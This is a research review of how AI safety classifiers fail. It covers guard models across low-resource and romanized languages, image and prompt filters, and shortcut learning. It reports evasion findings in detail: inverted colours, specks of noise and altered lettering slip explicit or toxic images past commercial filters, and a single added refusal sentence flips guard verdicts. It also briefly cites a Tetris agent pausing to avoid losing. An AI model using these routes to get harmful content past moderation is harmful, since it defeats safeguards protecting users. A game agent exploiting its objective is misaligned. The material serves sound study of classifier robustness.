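NSFW-T's result on African American English looked like a change of threshold. Research on chat models' internal activations has found a similar shift between languages, but in the opposite direction. In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) studied three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, in 23 languages. They sorted the languages by their share of Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages. Ten languages had more than 1% each, and six, including Swahili, Khmer and Yoruba, had less than 0.1% each.

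For the ten well-resourced languages, they averaged a model's activations on harmful prompts and on harmless ones, and subtracted the second average from the first. The result, scaled to length 1, is a direction v that points from harmless to harmful. A new prompt x with activations h(x) then gets the harmfulness score

s(x) = h(x) · v,

which works like a simple probe. The researchers applied v, unchanged, to the other languages and measured the AUC, the probability that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one. Guessing would give 0.5. Most languages were above 0.85, including many in which the model usually failed to refuse harmful requests.

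The information was therefore present, but harmful prompts scored lower. Suppose that in English harmful prompts score from 6 to 10 and harmless ones from 0 to 4, so a threshold of 5 separates them. If every score is 3 points lower in Khmer, harmful prompts score from 3 to 7 and harmless ones from −3 to 1. The AUC is still 1, and a threshold of 2 would make no errors. But with the English threshold of 5, about half of the harmful prompts pass, and there are no false alarms to alert the operator.

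Real scores overlap more than this, but choosing a new threshold using one or two labelled examples of each kind in the target language often raised the classifier's F1. A random direction with a threshold chosen from the same examples did worse, so the improvement depended on v as well as on the threshold.

Of the three models, Llama had the weakest results. Aziz and colleagues used a version of the classifier to steer each model towards refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. They measured selectivity, the percentage of harmful requests refused minus the percentage of harmless requests refused. With no examples from the six least-resourced languages, steering raised Qwen's selectivity in those languages from 15.3 to 38.6 but lowered Llama's from 26.6 to 19.0. With 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples per language, Llama's rose to 41.5. An operator therefore can't assume that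 a threshold that works in one language will work in another, even within the same model.

These are chat models, and no comparable study seems to cover dedicated guard models. The result applies most directly to probes, which compute their scores in nearly the same way.

### Guard models in African languages

Abdullahi and colleagues tested eight guard models on conversations about health, politics, religion and other subjects, based on questions from experts in six African countries. Each guard received a policy and a conversation and judged whether the assistant had broken the policy. The table gives F1 scores for three versions: everything in English, the conversation in one of ten African languages with the policy in English, and both in the African language.

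| Guard | All English | Conversation translated | Both translated |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 97.3 | 84.9 | 78.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B | 95.1 | 81.5 | 52.0 |
| CultureGuard | 86.8 | 69.9 | 67.0 |
| DynaGuard | 82.1 | 67.8 | 75.4 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 63.7 | 30.3 | 41.8 |
| PolyGuard | 58.3 | 60.5 | 60.9 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 50.2 | 44.5 | 37.6 |
| NeMoGuard | 36.9 | 1.8 | 1.4 |

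Seven of the eight classifiers scored lower when the text was not in English. Translating the policy as well lowered the larger gpt-oss-safeguard's score by almost another 30 points, so operators may get worse results if they write policies in the local language than if they keep them in English.

PolyGuard appears to be the exception because its scores were stable, but that stability is little evidence that it understood the text. Its developers trained it on 17 languages, none of them African. The researchers generated one compliant and one violating conversation from each question. If about half of the test conversations are violations, a guard that flagged everything would have an F1 of about 67. PolyGuard scored below that in all three versions.

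Error rates also varied by language, averaging 24% in Swahili and 44% in Nyanja when both parts were translated. The researchers had discarded translations that scored below 70%, which left 435 test items in Swahili and only 39 in Nyanja, so the Nyanja figure is less certain and more likely to include bad translations. But translation quality does not fully explain the differences. Ewe had some of the best-rated translations, and none of its 345 items were discarded, yet it had the highest error rate, 41%, when the policies were in English.

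The gap between English and other languages can be smaller. CREST, a small encoder that Bansal and Mishra trained on 13 languages, had an average F1 of 86.3 across six tests in English, and between 82.6 and 86.3 in eleven less-resourced languages absent from its training set. These averages make CREST look better than it is, because tests such as HarmBench contain only harmful requests, and a classifier that flags more of everything scores higher on them. One test came from the same collection as the training data and mixes safe and unsafe items. On that test, CREST did worse in all eleven languages than in English, by 0.9 points in Slovenian and 7.3 in Icelandic. All of these tests used machine translation.

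### Mixed languages and Latin letters

Many people mix languages in one sentence or type their own language in Latin letters. Kabir and colleagues tested both with 2,049 Bangla prompts, 1,351 of them unsafe. A translation model rewrote each prompt in Latin letters. For the mixed version, a program replaced about 40% of the words with English, Hindi or Urdu ones. The table shows the percentage of unsafe prompts that each of three guard models missed.

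| Guard | Bangla script | Mixed languages | Latin letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 57.3 | 60.1 | 51.8 |
| PolyGuard | 32.7 | 35.2 | 60.4 |
| IndicGuard | 30.3 | 32.3 | 62.9 |

Mixing foreign words into the prompts raised each guard's miss rate by only two or three points, while writing them in Latin letters roughly doubled the misses of the two better guards. *IndicGuard* (2026) describes testing its guard in Bangla (also called Bengali) and nine other Indian languages, but support for a language evidently doesn't guarantee support for the way people type it. Llama Guard 3 missed slightly fewer prompts in Latin letters. Without false-positive rates for the three forms, we can't tell whether it detected harm better in Latin letters or simply flagged more prompts.

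Six general-purpose language models followed the same pattern when asked to sort the same prompts into four levels of severity. On average, they labelled 47.0% of the unsafe prompts as safe in Bangla script, 49.1% in mixed form and 63.4% in Latin letters. Most of the flips were from correct to wrong. Command A+, the model with the largest change, went from a correct label to a wrong one on 12.7% of all prompts when the letters changed, and from wrong to correct on 0.7%.

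Nobody checked the Latin-letter versions by hand, and real users spell romanized Bangla in many different ways. Some of the "unsafe" prompts are merely offensive, and a guard with a narrower policy may be right to pass them. Counting those passes as misses inflates the miss rates in every column but can't explain the differences between columns.

The Urdu results in *'Ghaib in Translation' aka Unseen Harm* (2026) seem to conflict with those of the Bangla study, but they are weaker evidence. The paper reports that language models gave more stable verdicts on Urdu in Latin letters, and on Urdu mixed with English, than on Urdu in its usual Nastaliq script. However, each condition used a different dataset, and the labels in the mixed one concerned emotions instead of harm. The Bangla study compared the same prompts in each form. In the Russian test, transliteration also led to more errors of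 both kinds.

Mixing languages also had a small effect in *Going PLACES* (2026). People wrote mixed-language prompts for image generators, and Google Translate translated the non-English parts into English. The guard model ShieldGemma classified 2.13% of the prompts as safe in mixed form but unsafe in English.

Larger failures appear on CSRT, a set of mixed-language prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. Zhao and colleagues report an F1 of 0.81 for PolyGuard on this set, but only 0.56 for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard, which scored 0.85 on ordinary multilingual prompts. The exact scores are uncertain because Bansal and Mishra report 0.91 for PolyGuard and 0.77 for Llama Guard 3 on the same set, while Zhao and colleagues report 0.81 and 0.61. The two papers may have used different versions or settings, but both rank PolyGuard well ahead of Llama Guard 3.

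A classifier may not receive a request in the language the user typed. Some image generators rewrite prompts before producing an image. Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues (2026) found in *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* that DALL-E 3 and Imagen 4 returned every rewritten prompt in English, whichever of 15 languages it started in. A filter placed after the rewriting would have to handle only English, but its verdict would also depend on the translation.

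### Refusals by the chat model itself

Studies of multilingual safety often measure a chat model's refusals instead of classifier verdicts, and a model can refuse a harmful request that every classifier passed. A change of script can make a model worse at classifying harmful prompts but also less likely to comply with them. Command A+ labelled 49% of unsafe Bangla prompts as safe when they were written in Bangla script and 88% when they were written in Latin letters. When it had to answer the harmful requests, it complied with 32% of them in Bangla script and 18% in Latin letters. Kabir and colleagues suspect that it complied less often because it failed to understand the Latin-letter text, since it also gave far fewer suitable answers to prompts that were only offensive.

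On average, the three models that Aziz and colleagues studied refused 87.9% of harmful requests in the ten best-resourced languages but only 43.9% in the six least-resourced ones, where they also refused 9.8% of harmless requests. Even a correct internal classification did not always produce a refusal. After steering with 32 examples of each kind, Qwen still answered some harmful requests, 68% of which the researchers' classifier had labelled as harmful. In Gemma the figure was 6%, so nearly all of its remaining failures were classifier errors.

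Not all commercial chat models are less safe in low-resource languages than in English. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested 61 configurations of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek models on harmful requests in ten languages, with ten answers to each request. Twenty-two configurations were more vulnerable in English than in low-resource languages: all 16 Grok configurations, all four DeepSeek ones and two of the five Claude ones. GPT models were often least safe in Swahili or Javanese.

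The 22 configurations represent fewer than 22 separate models, because each configuration is a model at one of four settings for randomness. But the effect was large in Grok, whose configurations gave unsafe answers to 22.0% of requests in English and 12.3% in Bengali. A model that can't understand Bengali might seem safe because it gives useless answers, but the researchers found incomprehension in only 2.2% of Grok's answers, too few to explain the difference. On a second set of prompts, 22 of 53 configurations showed the same reversal. These included eight more GPT configurations and eight fewer Grok ones, so which models are weaker in English depends partly on the prompts.

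To find out why a given request fails in a given language, Zhang and colleagues modelled the probability of a safe answer in the way that exam designers model a correct answer:

P(safe) = σ(α[(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)]).

Here σ is the logistic function. θ is the model's general safety, and δ adjusts it for the language. β is how hard the request is to handle safely in English, γ is the extra difficulty of the language as a whole, and τ is the remaining difficulty of that request in that language. α measures how sharply the request separates safer models from less safe ones.

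Large values of τ were most common for requests about physical harm, such as theft and weapons. Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ, but native speakers found severe mistranslations behind some of the most extreme values. Other extreme cases had perfect translations, and for those the native speakers pointed to ideas specific to one culture.

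## Image filters

A change of form can flip a safety classifier's verdict at each stage of image generation. The request starts as text, which a language model may rewrite before the generator draws anything. The resulting picture also has a surface form, including its colours, sharpness, drawing style and any lettering.

### Where the verdict can flip

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a typical arrangement. Safety classifiers check the request and refuse it if it breaks the rules. If the request passes, a safety reasoning model checks any picture the user uploaded and the picture the generator produces. According to the *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, the next version has the same core safeguards with some additions.

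The request can change between these checks. In thinking mode, ChatGPT Images 2.0 can search the web and reason about a basic prompt before it generates an image. Google Cloud's *Use prompt rewriter* describes a feature that rewrites the user's prompt and is on by default for several Imagen 3 and 4 models. The service returns the rewritten prompt only if the original had fewer than 30 words, so a user with a longer prompt can't check whether the rewriting led to a blocked image.

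Users can sometimes work out which filter stopped them. Google Cloud's *Responsible AI and usage guidelines for Imagen* explains that an error message about the prompt means the prompt filter acted, while fewer pictures than requested means the picture filter blocked the rest. In *Imagen 3 filter sensitivity*, a post on a Google forum, a developer reports asking for a close-up of a man with a determined face and a sharp suit. The prompt passed, but the service blocked every picture, even though the developer had chosen the setting that blocks only high-risk content.

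### How picture filters work

A supervised classifier learns from labelled pictures and covers only the categories in its training data. One example is NudeNet, a small neural network that *UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) compared with other filters. Its developers trained it from scratch on about 160,000 pictures to recognise nudity, so it can't also detect self-harm.

Other filters compare a picture with stored concepts. Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022), in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, worked out from public code how the filter in an early version of Stable Diffusion did this. CLIP turns the finished picture into an embedding u. The filter stores embeddings c₁ to c₁₇ of 17 phrases, all related to sexual content, and computes the cosine similarity between u and each one:

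cos(u, cᵢ) = (u · cᵢ) / (‖u‖ ‖cᵢ‖).

The filter blocks a picture if its similarity to any of 17 concepts, cos(u, cᵢ), is greater than that concept's threshold, tᵢ. Three further concepts, all related to children, don't block anything by themselves, but if the picture is close enough to one of them, the filter lowers all 17 thresholds. For example, a picture with a similarity of 0.19 to a concept with a threshold of 0.20 normally passes, but the filter blocks it if a match with one of the three lowers the threshold to 0.18.

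Cosine similarity depends only on the angle between two embeddings, so an edit affects the verdict only if it changes the direction of the picture's embedding. Unexpected associations in CLIP can also cause false alarms. Rando and colleagues asked for a photograph of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, and the filter blocked 8 of 15 attempts. It blocked none when they replaced the name with "Joe Biden", "Penelope Cruz", "a man" or "a woman".

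Some filters vary this design. Q16 compares a picture with two learned embeddings, one for acceptable content and one for unacceptable content, and gives the picture the label of the closer one. Others use a small classifier trained on CLIP's embeddings. *Disciplined Diffusion* (2026) compares prompts with sets of harmless and harmful concepts instead of one concept at a time.

Vision-language models, which take both pictures and text as input, can answer a question about whether a picture is safe. In an example from *SingGuard* (2026), the guard describes a photograph of a rhinoceros near water, checks it against each rule in the policy and labels it safe. The guard can also give a verdict without the explanation.

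With this design, the wording of the question also affects the verdict. Qu and colleagues tested GPT-4V, an OpenAI model from 2023, with three prompts. Its F1 score was 0.61 when they asked only whether a picture was safe, 0.68 when they added definitions of unsafe content, and 0.71 when they also told it to forget its own definition. The definitions gave the model new information, but the last instruction mostly stressed that it should apply them.

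Any image filter will score some pictures close to its threshold. *MONET* (2026), which describes a large collection of training images, shows pictures arranged by their scores from two detectors. The content changes gradually from clearly safe to explicit, with no obvious gap in which to put a threshold.

### When an edit leaves the label unchanged

An edit tests for brittleness only if the correct label stays the same, which depends on both the picture and the policy.

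| Change | Label normally stays the same | Label may change |
|---|---|---|
| Compression | Fine detail is lost | The subject is no longer recognisable |
| Cropping | Only background is lost | The crop removes the harmful part, or the hospital setting that made nudity acceptable |
| Colour | A photograph becomes black and white | Blood can now pass for mud |
| Noise or blur | The subject is still clear | The blur hides an injury or a naked body |
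| Drawing style | The policy treats drawings like photographs | The policy exempts art |
| Photograph or generated image | The policy concerns only what the picture shows | The policy bans fake photographs of real events |
| Lettering | The same words appear in another font | Nobody can read the words any more |

Drawing style is the most disputed of these. Qu and colleagues call it an open question whether unsafe content is still unsafe in artistic form, and chose to judge only the content and its intention.

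The size of an edit is a poor guide to whether the label should change. *SafetyPairs* (2025) presents more than 1,500 pairs of pictures in which a small, targeted edit turns an unsafe picture into a safe one, so a filter that ignores small changes can also be wrong. Vision-language models often struggled to tell the safe picture from the unsafe one.

### Noise, paintings and generated pictures

*UnsafeBench* compares all three designs on the same data, though it is now mainly of historical interest because newer models have replaced those it tested. Qu and colleagues collected photographs and other pictures from the web, and AI-generated pictures from Lexica, an online gallery. After they discarded unclear ones, 10,146 remained, of which 4,048 were labelled unsafe. The three people who labelled them agreed only moderately, so some of the classifiers' errors may be disagreements about the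 label.

The researchers tested five conventional classifiers and three based on vision-language models. For every model except GPT-4V, whose internals are not public, they also measured robust accuracy, the share of correctly classified pictures that the model still gets right after they are altered. They drew three samples of 500 such pictures and changed each pixel value by at most 0.01, about 1% of the range if values run from 0 to 1. Some changes were random noise, and others were calculated by three different methods to cause an error. The table shows the average result for those three methods.

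| Classifier | Design | Random noise, web pictures | Deliberate change, web pictures | Deliberate change, generated pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NudeNet | Supervised, from scratch | 100.0% | 6.6% | 5.4% |
| Stable Diffusion's filter | Stored concepts | 100.0% | 21.7% | 14.1% |
| Q16 | Two learned embeddings | 100.0% | 22.3% | 14.3% |
| NSFW_Detector | Classifier on CLIP | 99.9% | 34.2% | 25.9% |
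| MultiHeaded | Classifier on CLIP | 100.0% | 34.3% | 21.1% |
| InstructBLIP | Vision-language model | 99.5% | 41.9% | 51.2% |
| LLaVA | Vision-language model | 94.5% | 65.1% | 56.8% |

Random noise had almost no effect because random changes mostly cancel out, whereas calculated ones all push the score the same way. In a linear classifier with n equally weighted inputs, a calculated change moves the score roughly √n times as far as a random one of the same size. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 inputs, so the factor is nearly 400. The noise was too faint to notice, so these results don't show how the classifiers would handle a grainy photograph.

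NudeNet was by far the least robust to deliberate changes. Qu and colleagues attribute this to its training from scratch, since the other classifiers build on models already trained on very large datasets. This is plausible, but NudeNet was the only classifier of its kind in the test and also had a different architecture.

All seven filters except InstructBLIP were less robust on generated pictures. The conventional classifiers tended to be less confident about these pictures, so a smaller change in score could cross the threshold. Training data also affected ordinary accuracy. On sexual content, Stable Diffusion's filter had an F1 of 0.83 for web pictures and 0.73 for generated ones. MultiHeaded, trained only on generated pictures, scored 0.69 for web pictures and 0.82 for generated ones.

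Those F1 scores come from different pictures, so they don't measure flips. In a smaller test, the researchers used an image model to repaint realistic unsafe pictures as oil paintings and rebuilt them as grids of smaller images. After they removed versions whose content had changed, 17 originals and 153 variants remained. Three classifiers trained on real-world pictures generally made more errors as the painting effect grew stronger and the grids larger. But the researchers had chosen originals that the classifiers labelled correctly, so accuracy could not rise.

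### Ordinary edits in 2025 and 2026

Alecci, Marchiori and colleagues (2026) report the most direct recent measurements in *Old Tricks, New Models*. They submitted 1,000 pornographic pictures to three commercial services, edited the ones each service flagged and submitted them again. The table shows the percentage of edited pictures that passed.

| Edit | Amazon Rekognition | Google SafeSearch | OpenAI omni-moderation |
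|---|---|---|---|
| Black and white | 1.8% | 1.1% | 4.2% |
| Colour channels swapped | 3.1% | 0.8% | 1.3% |
| Colours inverted | 44.0% | 6.3% | 8.1% |

Only the first of these is a common edit, and it rarely changed a verdict. Inverting the colours, which makes a picture look like a photographic negative, had a much larger effect on Amazon's service. The researchers counted a picture as unsafe if Amazon returned any warning label, and inversion removed every label from 423 of the 962 pictures it had flagged.

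OpenAI's service changed its verdict more often on other material. Turning pictures black and white changed its verdict on 16.3% of those it had flagged in three *UnsafeBench* categories (sexual content, violence and self-harm) and 13.6% of those it had flagged in a collection of memes. This is probably because these pictures started closer to the threshold. Before the edits, the service had flagged 91% of the pornographic pictures but only 23% of the *UnsafeBench* ones and 12% of the memes. Averaged over all the edits, verdicts changed most often for pictures of self-harm and generally least often for violent ones.

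Alecci and colleagues also added noise and blur. When they scattered black and white specks over the pornographic pictures, between 30% and 46% passed, depending on the service. They limited the distortion using a standard similarity measure, on which 1 means identical, but for this result they allowed scores as low as 0.6. Pictures that score this low are visibly degraded, so the figures overstate the effect of the slight noise in an ordinary photograph.

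The study counted only flips from unsafe to safe, so it can't show whether the edits made the services more lenient in general or worse at telling safe pictures from unsafe ones. It also didn't measure how often an edit causes a service to block a harmless picture. It reports no placebo test, which matters most for the smallest rates, and it leaves out compression and cropping, two of the most common changes to pictures online.

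The closest evidence on compression comes from vision-language models answering general questions. In *VLM-RobustBench* (2026), the mildest edits turned about 1.8% of answers on one benchmark from right to wrong and 1.1% from wrong to right. With the strongest graded edits, these figures rose to 6.3% and 1.8%. Heavy JPEG compression and large changes in brightness flipped fewer answers than edits that moved or resampled pixels, such as a mild frosted-glass distortion. *Response Wide Shut?* (2025) reports that these models are fairly robust to many common kinds of image damage, presumably because their training images contain plenty of it. Guards built on such models may be similarly robust, but a safety verdict can depend on a borderline score, while benchmark questions have clear answers.

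*On the Robustness of Vision-Language Models in Zero-shot Privacy Classification* (2025) studies how compression, brightness and noise affect judgements of whether a photograph is private. It warns that opposite flips can cancel out in tests of pictures too.

Some guards give verdicts that don't depend on the picture. In *Omni-UBench*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) replaced pictures with blank ones of the same size, and guards still often labelled the input unsafe. The guards also flagged harmless pictures when the accompanying text was harmless but resembled standard jailbreak phrases. Such a guard could pass a test of picture edits simply because the picture has little effect on its verdict.

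Deliberate attacks can have a much larger effect than ordinary edits. In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) imperceptibly altered harmless pictures and got four guard models to flag them in 78% to 84% of attempts.

### Harmful text inside a picture

A filter can judge words in a picture only if it can read them. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *An Image is Worth a Thousand Toxic Words*, tested this with OASIS, a program for metamorphic testing, which compares the verdicts on an item and an altered copy. They inspected 5,000 pictures from four social media sites and found 240 toxic ones that someone had apparently altered to avoid moderation. From these they derived 21 rules for altering the lettering, the layout or the whole picture.

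OASIS took sentences that a service had labelled toxic, turned them into pictures under each rule, and counted how many the service then missed. The table gives the results for abusive language. The second column is the unweighted average across the 21 rules, and the third weights each rule by how often it occurred among the 240 real pictures.

| Service | Missed, equal weights | Missed, weighted by real use | Rules with at most 10% missed | Rules with at least 90% missed |
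|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 56% | 35% | 7 | 8 |
| Microsoft | 48% | 33% | 6 | 6 |
| Alibaba | 62% | 52% | 1 | 10 |
| Baidu | 57% | 48% | 6 | 9 |
| Tencent | 41% | 36% | 6 | 4 |

The paper emphasises error rates of up to 100%, but the services handled many of the changes well. A different font, for example, led to miss rates of 2% to 30%. The same change could also affect services very differently. When OASIS rotated the whole picture, the miss rate was 0% for Google and 100% for Baidu.

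About 60% of the results lie at one extreme or the other. This suggests that the services usually failed to read the text, rather than reading it and misjudging it. If the altered lettering had only shifted scores slightly towards the threshold, more results would probably lie in the middle. The services detected 97.8% of 150 unaltered hateful, pornographic or advertising pictures from the web.

Twenty people rated a sample of 210 altered pictures for toxicity, and the average was 4.46 out of 5, so most of the harm evidently remained. But the sample had only ten pictures per rule, and the paper gives no ratings for individual rules. According to the paper, some altered text, such as mirrored text, is hard for people to read. Some of the pictures that the filters missed may therefore contain text that a person would not have understood at a glance either.

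The researchers also tested a filter that extracts text from a picture and passes it to a BERT classifier. They retrained both the extractor and the classifier on 1,000 examples that had fooled the filter. Depending on the rule, the miss rate was between 44% and 100% before retraining and between 4% and 36% afterwards, with no loss of accuracy on ordinary text. The retraining examples came from the same rules as the test, so this doesn't show that the filter would handle a new kind of change.

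Image generators sometimes misspell the words they draw, and these accidental errors can change a text classifier's verdict on the words after the prompt has passed. *Beautiful Images, Toxic Words* (2025) shows generated pictures whose lettering people could still recognise as offensive, although a text classifier gave the extracted words a toxicity score below 0.1.

### Why prompt and picture filters disagree

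Zhang and colleagues, whose T2I-RiskyPrompt benchmark supplied the harmful prompts for the dialect study, ran prompt filters and image filters on the same requests to an early Stable Diffusion model. The table shows the percentage of prompts that still produced a harmful image. NSFW-I is the classifier that *UnsafeBench* calls NSFW_Detector.

| Filter | What it checks | Explicit sexual content | Weapons and conflict | Logos | All 14 categories |
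|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 97.6% | 84.6% | 73.7% | 79.0% |
| Word list | Prompt | 2.1% | 22.2% | 2.3% | 11.9% |
| NSFW-T | Prompt | 1.3% | 11.0% | 62.7% | 17.0% |
| NSFW-I | Picture | 17.2% | 81.6% | 73.7% | 66.2% |
| Q16 | Picture | 83.4% | 36.5% | 72.0% | 51.0% |

Much of the disagreement comes from what each filter covers. NSFW-I looks for sexual content, so it stopped no pictures of logos. Zhang and colleagues also conclude that harm is easier to detect in prompts than in pictures, because specific words often reveal it. This may be right, but their test favours prompt filters. They wrote the word list for this benchmark, and they don't report how often it raised false alarms, which a broad list tends to cause. They also generated two pictures per prompt and counted a failure if either harmful picture got through. If a picture filter had a 70% chance of catching each harmful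 picture, independently of the other, it would stop both only 49% of the time.

Chance also affects the verdict. *Wukong Framework for Not Safe For Work Detection in Text-to-Image systems* (2025) points out that one prompt can produce both safe and unsafe pictures, because a generator starts each picture from random noise. A prompt filter has to give one verdict for all of them. If the image filter independently blocked each picture of Trump in the pool with a probability of 8 in 15, a request for four pictures would return some but not all of them about 87% of the time.

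The prompt filter and the picture filter also have different information. A prompt may reveal that a harmless-looking floor plan is for a burglary. The picture may include something the prompt didn't mention, such as a naked figure the generator adds to a beach party. Rewording a prompt can flip the prompt filter's verdict and barely affect the picture filter's. In the dialect study, for example, dialect had little effect on the image generator, so a picture filter would have judged much the same pictures. Automatic rewriting can have the opposite effect, since a prompt may pass the filter in the user's words and then produce a different picture once it is rewritten.

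A product that blocks a request whenever any one check flags it will miss less harm but raise more false alarms. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) describes tests of an earlier image generator built into a chat model. The tests used thousands of conversations based on testers' attempts to get around its safeguards. With filters on prompts and pictures, 4.5% of results broke the rules and the system wrongly refused 5.9% of acceptable requests. When the chat model could also refuse, rule-breaking results fell to 2.9%, but wrongful refusals rose to 14.4%.

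## What the flips show about learned features

When a reworded request gets a different verdict, researchers often conclude that the classifier responds to wording instead of harm. This argument assumes that the rewrite kept the meaning and that it caused the change of verdict. Both assumptions are empirical, and either can be false. The argument also assumes that a classifier that used only meaning would have given both versions the same verdict, which is true by definition.

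Even if all three hold, the conclusion is modest. Something other than meaning affected the score, but meaning may still have counted for much more. Suppose a classifier's log-odds are the sum of a part that depends on meaning and a part that depends on form. Both parts vary normally around the threshold, and the meaning part has six times the standard deviation of the form part. Form then accounts for only 1/37 of the variance, or under 3%. Two wordings of the same request have scores with a correlation of ρ = 36/37, and the chance that they fall on opposite sides of the threshold is

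arccos(ρ) / π ≈ 7.4%.

A classifier that depends almost entirely on meaning can therefore have a flip rate of 7%. Real scores are often further from the threshold than this example assumes, so the same flip rate could also mean that the classifier depends more on form.

### Did the meaning stay the same?

Capital letters can express anger. In a tense exchange, "GIVE IT BACK" is closer to a threat than the same words in lower case, so a harassment classifier may be correct to raise its score for the capitals. But a question about how a toxin damages nerve cells is no more dangerous in capitals, so the same increase would be an error there.

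The strongest evidence comes from changes that a program can reverse exactly, such as the tool-call formats that Demirkiran and Ernstberger converted back to the original. Paraphrases are weaker evidence because even a careful one can change the meaning by softening an insult or adding a justification.

The form of a request can also be evidence of harm, even when it doesn't change the meaning. If people with harmful requests garble their text three times as often as other users, garbled text should triple the odds that a request is harmful. A classifier that has learned this is using something other than meaning, but it isn't making a statistical mistake.

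### Did the rewrite cause the flip?

A classifier's verdict on an item very close to the threshold can change for almost no reason. *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) measured this in eleven language models that acted as judges. Each judge read two answers to the same prompt and chose the safer one or declared a tie. The researchers turned off random sampling and repeated the comparisons. GPT-4 Turbo changed 5.7% of its choices, Llama 3 70B 4.2% and GPT-4o 3.1%, while the other eight changed at most 1.6%.

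A judge's choice can flip partly because the server groups incoming requests differently each time, which slightly alters the arithmetic. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant argue that such small differences can change a choice only if the judge had rated the two answers almost equally. A flip between two answers rated this closely reveals very little about what the judge has learned.

Unfamiliar text can also cause flips without any misleading cue. If a classifier can't make out part of a request, its score may drift towards the average for its training data. If half of that data was harmful, a benign request's score might rise from 0.1 to 0.4 and a harmful one's fall from 0.9 to 0.6. With a threshold of 0.5, this drift alone flips neither verdict, but a small random shift is now more likely to do so, which makes both false positives and false negatives more common. The rise in both kinds of error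 on the altered Russian requests fits this account.

A shortcut feature should push scores in one direction, and further than equally unfamiliar text without the cue does. The matched typos in the dialect study therefore provide a useful comparison. They left NSFW-T's false alarms unchanged, while Chicano English nearly tripled them.

### How training data creates shortcut features

A shortcut feature is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but is not what makes content harmful. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) explains that a model that relies on one does well on its training data and on test items from the same source, but poorly on data from elsewhere. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes cases across machine learning, including a program that was supposed to learn to play Tetris but learned to pause the game so that it never lost.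 It also reports that pretraining on large amounts of unlabelled text, as in BERT and GPT-2, had not solved the problem.

Training is part of the explanation. With the usual loss function, the correction a model receives from an example is proportional to the gap between its predicted probability and the correct label. At the start, the model may predict 0.5 for a harmful example labelled 1, a gap of 0.5. If learning an easy cue raises the prediction to 0.99, the gap shrinks to 0.01 and the correction is one-fiftieth as large. The example then does little to teach the model a harder feature, such as the writer's intent.

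*DeShortcut-Align* (2026) offers an intuitive explanation of how reasoning models learn to refuse: early in training they pick up formatting and alarming keywords, the loss collapses, and they learn little about harmful intent. The paper concerns models that answer requests, but guard models learn from labels in much the same way. A more powerful network does not necessarily help. In the experiments of *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, the bias towards shortcuts was greater in nonlinear models than in linear ones and grew with depth.

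Refusals show how such a cue gets into the data. To train an output classifier, developers need both harmful and harmless answers to harmful prompts. They often get the harmless ones from models trained to refuse and the harmful ones from models without that training. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) counted the results in two widely used training sets.

| Answer to a harmful prompt | WildGuardMix | GR-Train |
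|---|---|---|
| Refuses, labelled harmless | 10,651 | 19,636 |
| Refuses, labelled harmful | 0 | 114 |
| Complies, labelled harmless | 2,294 | 2,833 |
| Complies, labelled harmful | 8,341 | 20,491 |

A rule that labelled every refusal harmless and every other answer harmful, without checking whether the content could hurt anyone, would be right on 89% of these WildGuardMix answers and 93% of the GR-Train ones. WildGuardMix also has no harmful answers that contain a refusal, so a guard can't learn from it that such answers exist.

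### Refusals that change the verdict

Feng and colleagues then tested whether guards had learned this association. They took answers already labelled harmful and added only one sentence of refusal. They tried three refusal sentences and three control sentences that refused nothing, such as an unrelated fact. An answer that gives harmful information is still harmful if it also contains a refusal, so the correct label stays the same. The sentences were ordinary English, so unfamiliar text is unlikely to explain any flips.

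The table covers 282 harmful answers from WildGuardMix's test set. It shows the percentage for which at least one of the three sentences, placed at the start, changed the verdict from harmful to harmless.

| Guard | Refusal sentences | Control sentences | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | 37.7 | 0.7 | 37.0 |
| GuardReasoner 1B | 21.7 | 5.0 | 16.7 |
| GuardReasoner 8B | 16.0 | 5.7 | 10.3 |
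| Llama Guard 3 1B | 18.1 | 4.6 | 13.5 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 6.4 | 4.3 | 2.1 |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 8.9 | 5.0 | 3.9 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 6.0 | 3.9 | 2.1 |
| Llama Nemotron Safety Guard V2 8B | 5.6 | 5.3 | 0.3 |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B | 4.9 | 3.6 | 1.4 |

WildGuard's result is worse than it looks because it caught only 67% of the answers in their original form and then lost more than half of those detections. For the larger Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard models, the refusals changed the verdict on only about six more answers than the controls did, which is weak evidence of a shortcut. Feng and colleagues also found flips when the refusal came later in the answer and on other test sets, often at higher rates, but they report controls only for the setting in the table.

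Differences in training data are the most likely cause of this pattern. WildGuard learned from WildGuardMix, and the GuardReasoner models learned from GR-Train. The two Nemotron guards, which barely reacted, learned from Aegis2, whose developers had added 5,200 harmless answers that do more than refuse, for example by explaining the danger or suggesting an alternative. But this explanation is unproven, because the guards also differ in their underlying models and training methods, and the study did not retrain one guard on both kinds of data.

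The cue involves meaning. In WildGuard, the flip rate rose as the added sentence expressed a more complete refusal, and a fragment of the same sentence with no refusal in it flipped no verdicts. The guard apparently detects the refusal and gives it too much weight. The contrast between "surface" and "meaning" is too simple here, because a feature can be meaningful and still be the wrong one for the task.

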